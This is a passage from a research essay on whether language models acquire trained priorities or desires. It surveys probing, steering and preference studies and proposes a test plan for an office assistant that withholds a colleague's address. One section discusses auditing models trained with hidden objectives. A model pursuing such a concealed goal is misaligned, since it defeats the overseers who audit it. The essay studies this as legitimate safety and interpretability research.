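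Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But in Llama 3.2 1B, even the smallest addition also made the model less likely to accept the false facts, so the traces weakened partly because the model learned less. This drop was much smaller in the other two models.

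Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues also compared narrowly tuned chat models with their base models. Although this comparison covered all of post-training, the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as in the earlier comparison. So if a developer's last training stage is narrow, comparing the base model with the final one may mostly show the effects of that stage.

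The objection applies most directly to the models in *AuditBench* that learned from documents, which were also the easiest to audit. The agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on those with the milder confession training, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The original hidden-objective model also learned from synthetic documents. Its generalisation to held-out flaws is still evidence about what it learned, but the audits' success is weaker evidence of how easily researchers could find a priority that emerged from varied data.

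### Probing for learned feedback

Another approach is to look for the feedback itself in a model's activations. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that training caused and that makes the model do better on the training objective. They studied four small models, the largest with 2 billion parameters.

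In one task, they rewarded three of the models for continuing film reviews positively. The reward for a text $s$ came from a list in which people had rated words from −4 to 4:

$$R(s) = \text{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{t \in s} V(t),\, -10,\, 10\right)$$

$V(t)$ is the rating of word $t$, and "clip" keeps the total between −10 and 10. The researchers then took sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", made the distance positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, and trained a probe to predict the signed distance.

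If training had taught the models the word ratings, the probe's predictions should rank words in the same order as the ratings. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.093 in the best model and 0.042 and 0.023 in the others. In the best model, the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It predicted the correct sign for 76% to 92% of words, but the signs in the probe's training data came from the experimenters' division of words into positive and negative.

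In two other tasks, the researchers used DPO to make models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. Probes that classified activations as positive or negative were at least 99.8% accurate in all eight cases. The researchers take such results as evidence that the probes can recover learned feedback.

A simpler explanation is that the probes detected toxicity. They were almost equally accurate on models trained to avoid toxic text and models trained to produce it, as we would expect if both still represented toxicity as they had before training. The main results do not include probes of the untuned models, which might have been just as accurate. A better test would take the probe from a model trained to avoid toxic text and apply it to the version trained to produce such text. Its readings should stay the same if it detects toxicity and reverse if it detects learned reward.

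Marks, Abdullah and colleagues also removed features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. These features may have some effect, but removing a model's representation of positive words would probably make its reviews less positive even if the model had never been trained with a reward.

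### Reward and punishment in a maze of emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to use a reward with as little meaning as possible by training language models to move through a maze made of emoji. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and receipts were neutral. The main effects were the same when they swapped the emoji in a control experiment, so those effects depend on the reward and not on what the emoji mean.

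From the trained models, they took the average activations for moves that led to rewarded ($g$), punished ($m$) and neutral ($p$) squares, and calculated a vector for each outcome by subtracting the average of the other two:

$$v_{\text{reward}} = g - \tfrac{1}{2}(m+p), \qquad v_{\text{punishment}} = m - \tfrac{1}{2}(g+p)$$

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Part of this follows from the formulas, which would give a cosine of −0.5 if $g$, $m$ and $p$ were all equally far apart, with no special opposition between reward and punishment. But the vectors were still opposed when Han and colleagues subtracted only the neutral average, which would give a cosine of +0.5 in the same situation. In *functional wellbeing*, an extension by another researcher, the vectors became opposed as training progressed.

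On tasks unrelated to the maze, steering with the punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more often, express more uncertainty and keep going back over their reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The axis between the two vectors also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Han and colleagues call it a functional welfare axis, meaning that it represents how well things are going for the system, given its goals. They make no claim about whether the models have experiences.

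They then applied the vectors to models that had never been trained on the maze. Steering had the same effects, and the axis still separated correct from incorrect answers. It did not separate rewarded from punished squares, which these models had not learned to distinguish. The axis and its influence on behaviour must therefore have existed before maze training, which connected new situations to it.

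The conference abstract *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that most of the effects remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so the axis is not a specific sign of learning from reward. There is no good evidence that the models acquired a lasting preference for rulers. Han doubts that they "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although the team did not test this rigorously.

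For the office assistant, this suggests that post-training could teach the model that giving away Ruth's address counts as things going badly, and an existing evaluative state could then lead the model to withhold it. Post-training might not need to create any such state.

### Fifty preferred words

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) is the best example of varying the training signal. It uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the current approach is to succeed. The researchers found a direction for value in Qwen3-8B using 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only "+1" or "−1". They took the first paragraph after the assistant discovers the rule and calculated the average activation after the words that satisfy the rule minus the average before them.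 Steering towards high value made the model correct itself less often, and steering towards low value made it backtrack more.

They then used DPO to train fifty copies of the model, each to choose a different word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. When they placed each option in turn in the Assistant's reply, the preferred word had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. In ten more copies trained to avoid a word, that word had the lowest value in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

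The preferred word's value also rose in ordinary sentences, about 25 times as much as the values of the 49 words that other copies had learned to prefer. Those words are a good control because the copies started from the same model and received the same kind of training, so the difference must come from which word the training favoured.

Training even affected unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues told models to use a particular word in variable names, models trained to prefer the word wrote fewer comments in their code, and models trained to avoid it wrote more.

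But this state does not seem to determine which word the model chooses. Its value did not rise in the same way where the word appeared in the user's list, before the model had chosen. Steering an option's value there did not make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is.

They also leave open whether the axis comes from pretraining or post-training, although post-training seems to have changed what the axis responds to. Across 55,000 user prompts, the tuned model assigned low value to politically sensitive questions and high value to precise requests for information. The base model did not show these patterns.

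Training the office assistant to refuse could work in the same way, by making it more confident once it has begun to refuse. A probe on its replies would then find a state that training had changed, even though the assistant had made its choice before that state appeared. To test for a priority, researchers would have to find a difference between the copies that exists before the first word of the reply, and show that swapping it changes what the assistant does.

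## What counts as sufficient evidence

The copies of Qwen that learned to prefer a word illustrate how an argument for a priority can fail, because the state that training changed did not seem to determine which word the model chose. To conclude that a model has a trained motivational structure, researchers need evidence for six premises, all about the same state:

| Premise | Test that supports it | Result that defeats it |
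|---|---|---|
| 1. The state encodes how the options compare | A probe predicts choices on new topics | A text-only baseline does as well |
| 2. The state is evaluative | The readout follows changes in preference while the option's text stays the same | The readout stays the same, or follows what the role requires when the model chooses otherwise |
| 3. The model uses the state to choose | Swapping the state between runs changes the choice | Swapping every direction that carries the information changes nothing, even with possible backups held fixed |
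| 4. It does so by its natural mechanism | The effect remains when later neurons stay within their ordinary range | One direction has an effect but copying the whole activation has none |
| 5. The state ranks options across contexts | The same weights predict choices in new wordings, formats and tasks | The ranking disappears in a new task that the model is able to do |
| 6. The training in question created or reshaped the state | Copies trained with opposite rewards differ in the state and in its effect on choice | The copies do not differ |

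A failed ablation does not defeat premise 3, because a second state may be enough to produce the same choice.

Researchers can easily support different premises with evidence about different states. In Gemma, for example, the layers where a probe decoded preferences best were mostly not the ones where steering worked best. Supporting all six premises is also demanding, because researchers who are 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ confident in all six. None of the experiments described so far supports all six for the same state in a language model.

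### Could a model misjudge its own preference?

The first three premises resemble the account of representation in Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

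On one account, a successful probe shows that a model contains information about a property. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain but leaves probes for other properties unaffected. If the output then gets worse, the model was using the information. Removing Gemma's preference vector did not meet this standard, because new probes could still read preferences from the remaining directions.

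Harding illustrates misrepresentation by imagining that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter could shift the activations until plausible probes lean towards "noun", again without changing other properties. If BERT then accepted the sentence, misrepresentation would explain its original mistake.

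*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The third is still worth considering for preferences, because it is unclear what getting a preference wrong would involve. "Waltzes" is a noun in that sentence whatever BERT's activations are, but no such fact determines how much the office assistant favours disclosure. If the state simply is the assistant's preference on that occasion, it can't be mistaken. The same is true under the Thurstonian model, which draws a new utility each time.

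Error becomes possible if the assistant has a standing priority from which a single evaluation can depart. Suppose its choices over hundreds of requests fit $s = b - kh$ with $k = 2$. A new request has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2, so $s$ should be −1 and the assistant should decline, but it discloses. There are at least three possible explanations:

- It mistook Ruth's home for a branch office and represented the harm as 1, which gives $s = 1$. Correcting the harm state should make it decline.
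- It represented the benefit and the harm correctly but still arrived at $s = 1$. Correcting the harm state would change nothing, but correcting $s$ should make it decline.
- Something in the conversation lowered $k$ to 1. The result, $s = 3 - 2 = 1$, then accurately reflects a different preference.

Only the second explanation involves misjudging the preference itself. To distinguish it from a change in $k$, the experimenter could add more requests to the same conversation. A lower $k$ should shift all the evaluations predictably, while errors should be more scattered. The experimenter could also let the assistant reason for longer. If it then returned to declining, the first evaluation would look like a mistake by the assistant's own standard.

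### What a desire would require

A state could meet all of Harding's criteria without being a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of theories on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Critics object that these theories fail to separate desires from judgements, because judging something to be good can also dispose a person to act. A variant holds that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action. If training can give a state its function, premise 6 bears on whether the state is a desire as well as on where it came from.

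Butlin's requirements are stricter. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises his 2024 paper on language agents, which are language models with added software that lets them remember and act. Butlin accepts that many of them are agents, because they can adapt their outputs to serve a goal over several steps. But he does not think representing a goal is enough for desire. He uses the philosopher Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on radios although he sees no value in doing so. The state is isolated from everything he cares about.

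According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions. The agent must use the state in practical reasoning, where actions can succeed or fail as means to its objectives. It must also acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them coherent, such as learning from a common reward signal or giving up desires that frustrate one another. The 25 characters of Smallville, a virtual town of language agents, fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but not on those goals.

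Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree, arguing that language agents like these already have desires according to most leading theories of mind. The slides leave open whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desires.

The conditions suggest useful experiments. If the office assistant refuses requests for addresses but does nothing else to protect them, it resembles Radioman. If it uses a concern for privacy in practical reasoning, it should also, without being told, remove Ruth's address before forwarding an email or choose a delivery service that hides it. Swapping the state that represents harm to Ruth should then change these actions as well as the refusals.

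Coherence is harder to assess. In the abstract of a forthcoming chapter (listed on PhilPeople), Butlin notes that reinforcement learning resembles forms of learning associated with human and animal desires. Post-training often applies one reward signal to many kinds of request, which might satisfy part of his second condition. But Chawla and colleagues found cycles in a model's choices, which suggests that the resulting preferences are not fully coherent.

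### Final and instrumental priorities

A final priority favours something for its own sake, while an instrumental one favours it as a means to something else. The office assistant might withhold Ruth's address because it gives weight to her privacy, or because it predicts that disclosure would lead to a complaint. Let $F$ be the value of withholding for its own sake, $p$ the probability that withholding prevents a complaint, and $G$ the value of preventing one. The total value of withholding is

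$$V = F + pG$$

An assistant with $F = 2$ and $G = 0$ has $V = 2$. So does one with $F = 0$, $p = 0.5$ and $G = 4$. If steering adds 1 to $V$, both assistants withhold the address more often, and the experimenter can't tell them apart.

In his talk on AI welfare, Butlin asks whether the evaluations made by the value network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, could count as valenced experiences. The network rates possible future positions, which makes moves towards highly rated positions more likely. If an experimenter raised the rating of one position, the program would tend to head for it, even though the position matters only as a means to winning.

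A better test changes the connection between the means and the end. If the assistant learns that nobody can complain, $p$ falls to 0. A purely instrumental priority should then disappear, but a final one should remain. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-OSS-20B, although they did not change its activations. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

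The sharp drop suggests that the key's value was mainly instrumental. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining 17% reflects an association from training data, since keys usually help in games, so it need not mean that the agent valued keys for their own sake. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same layout without the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be due to chance. An agent that keeps pursuing something after it stops being useful may therefore value it for its own sake, or may be acting out of habit.

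A priority that seems final may also be instrumental to another. Even an assistant that ignores complaints might protect addresses only because disclosure could endanger people. Safety would then be its final priority, and privacy a means to it. A case where disclosure endangers no one but Ruth still objects would test this.

### Is there a fact about an agent's goal?

The same conduct can be described as protecting privacy, safety or Ruth's wishes. This is central to the sceptical argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), which argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

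One thing they criticise is a behavioural definition under which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its actions. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always add further distinctions. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching perfectly. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

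The mouse's goal is still difficult to identify when we look inside it, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and one system may contain several implementations. Part of a goal can also lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. Research on real mice suggests that they can represent progress through a task without explicitly representing its goal.

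Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of probe could explain this, but believe the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

This experiment does not support such a general conclusion. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so raw weights can be hard to compare even when the functions clearly differ. Running the networks on some examples would probably have revealed which task each had learned. Classifying data points is also not much like choosing between outcomes. Methods in this field usually compare activations within one network while it makes a choice, and the experiment did not test that.

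The problem of granularity is more serious, but it mostly affects open-ended questions such as "what is the assistant's goal?" An experiment can answer a narrower question, such as whether harm to Ruth or the word "address" causes a refusal, without listing every possible goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, but they would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations.

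Another difficulty is that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by estimating a model's abilities from subtasks, then measuring how fully it uses them on the whole task. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could, in theory, handle some of their odd cases.

An agent can also fail because it has a false picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues try to account for this in a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, arguing that researchers should assess goal-directedness from actions, beliefs and plans together. Their agent performed worse as the grids became larger and more obstructed, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent did not rely on a particular layout.

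They then used a small neural network probe to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activations. It classified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with less than 40% for a linear probe. The neural network probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but not exactly on them. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstruction, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

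That figure should be compared with a baseline. In a nearly open grid, about two of the four possible moves lead towards any given goal, so roughly half of the mistakes would look correct even on an unrelated map. The actual share in such grids was well above this, at 88.4%, but in the most maze-like grids it was only 37.4%. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did (about 87% against 82.5%), so the agent may have had a more accurate map than the probe could recover.

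Probes could also decode some of the agent's plans. After the agent had reasoned about its move, a probe predicted the next step correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Probes decoded plans of five or more steps more accurately before reasoning than after, but accuracy was below 10% even then.

These findings answer part of the sceptical case, because they use the agent's own representation of the grid to explain behaviour that the goal alone does not predict. But most attempts to change the agent's moves by patching failed, and Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open challenge. The goal also came from the prompt, so even a complete causal account would explain how the model pursues an assigned goal without showing that training gave it a priority of its own.

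### Reading activations or changing the prompt

Tools that read activations would be more useful if they helped to predict what a model will do in new situations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It samples 30 responses to each prompt, flags unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain each case. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

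The researchers then gave an AI agent a transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also examine the model's activations up to five times with a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of the three tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three model families.

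The agents made some use of the tools. In the coding case, one tool's output indicated that Gemma was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent predict that the parameter names mattered. In other cases, the output was misleading or omitted the relevant information. Most outputs described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but hardly ever described a causal connection between them.

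Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours in this test were simple, and that more sophisticated ones might have clearer internal representations. They also say that developers often use these tools to find out what a model believed, not what it would have done after an edit. Anyone who can run the model can get the test's answers directly, whereas developers usually use the tools when no direct answer is available. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

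The study tested only tools that read activations, so it is not evidence against patching or steering. But it does show that little may follow from premises 1 and 2 alone.

Changing the prompt tests causes more directly, although it does not reveal the mechanism. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, preferred outcomes did not improve the models' work. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the experiments, adds that harmful outcomes, such as the sponsor funding biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, made it worse, so the models were not ignoring what the sponsor would do with the money. But they wrote no better when the stated outcome was saving 1,000 lives than when no outcome was stated.

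The post's result counts against premise 5 for these utilities, because a ranking that predicted the model's choices between outcomes had no detectable effect when the model could act to bring about one of those outcomes. The post also concludes that, without further evidence, we should assume the models have no desires. That seems too strong, since a conscientious writer might do equally good work for every sponsor.

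Preferences can also change between questionnaires and games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight three models gave to their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. When asked directly, all three weighted their own and the partner's payoffs about equally and gave the environment a high weight. In games, they gave the partner and the environment less weight, and in one shared-resource game the environment's weight was close to zero for all three. Part of the difference may come from the games, because different preferences can lead to the same move when the outcomes align.

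### A test plan for Ruth's address

Two behavioural tests would separate the three explanations of the office assistant's refusal if only one of them were at work: asking which door the courier should knock on, and deleting the confidentiality instruction and the secretary role. But an assistant that both reacts to words and obeys its prompt would decline in both tests, exactly like one with a ranking. The experimenter therefore also has to make both changes at once:

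| Condition | Words only | Obedience only | Words and obedience | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier question, instruction kept | Discloses | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Home-address question, instruction deleted | Declines | Discloses | Declines | Declines |
| Courier question, instruction deleted | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses | Declines |

Before running these tests, the experimenter should check that the assistant understands that answering the courier question would reveal where Ruth lives. Otherwise it might disclose her address by mistake, even if it gives her privacy a lot of weight.

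The predictions also need thresholds. With 200 varied requests in each condition, the margin of error on a refusal rate is at most about 7 percentage points. The experimenter could count a refusal rate of 70% or more as declining, 30% or less as disclosing, and anything in between as a sign of mixed mechanisms. Fixing these thresholds in advance keeps the experimenter from interpreting a rate of 55% as support for whichever explanation they prefer.

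If the assistant declines in all three conditions, a ranking could explain it, but the assistant might also be cautious about any request that could harm somebody, without considering the benefit. Behaviour alone also can't show that it uses separate internal states for harm and benefit, so the next experiment swaps these states.

The experimenter first estimates $k$ from the assistant's choices on one set of requests and finds subspaces for harm and benefit on another. To vary the harm, a note in the directory could state that Ruth publishes her address on her website, or that she has moved to get away from somebody. To vary the benefit, the user could mention that the florist delivers only to homes and will not refund him. Suppose the estimate is $k = 2$, and the starting point is a courier question with no instruction, a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2. The predictions are:

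| State copied from another run | Ranking with $k = 2$ | Caution that ignores benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 - 4 = -1$, declines | Declines |
| Harm of 1 | $3 - 2 = 1$, discloses | Discloses |
| Benefit of 5 | $5 - 4 = 1$, discloses | Declines |
| Benefit of 5 and harm of 3 | $5 - 6 = -1$, declines | Declines |

Swapping in the higher benefit distinguishes a ranking from caution. The full predicted pattern is also fairly specific, because it occurs only if $k$ is between about 1.7 and 2.5. If the $k$ estimated from the choices had been 4, the same results would count against the claim that these states explain the choices.

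Some of the trials should have the assistant fill in a delivery label with either Ruth's home or her desk instead of replying in words, because a state that only raises the logit of "Sorry" should not affect the label. The experiment also needs two controls: swapping harm states between two runs with equal harm should change nothing, and the effects should remain when every later neuron stays within its ordinary range, as in Liu and Chen's test.

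This plan would separate the three mechanisms but would not show where a ranking came from. To show that, the experimenter would have to repeat the swaps in copies trained with opposite rewards, and predict a higher $k$ in the copy rewarded for discretion. The behavioural tests should come first because they take little work. If the assistant understands the courier question but still gives Ruth's address once the instruction is removed, there is little reason to look for a privacy priority in its activations.
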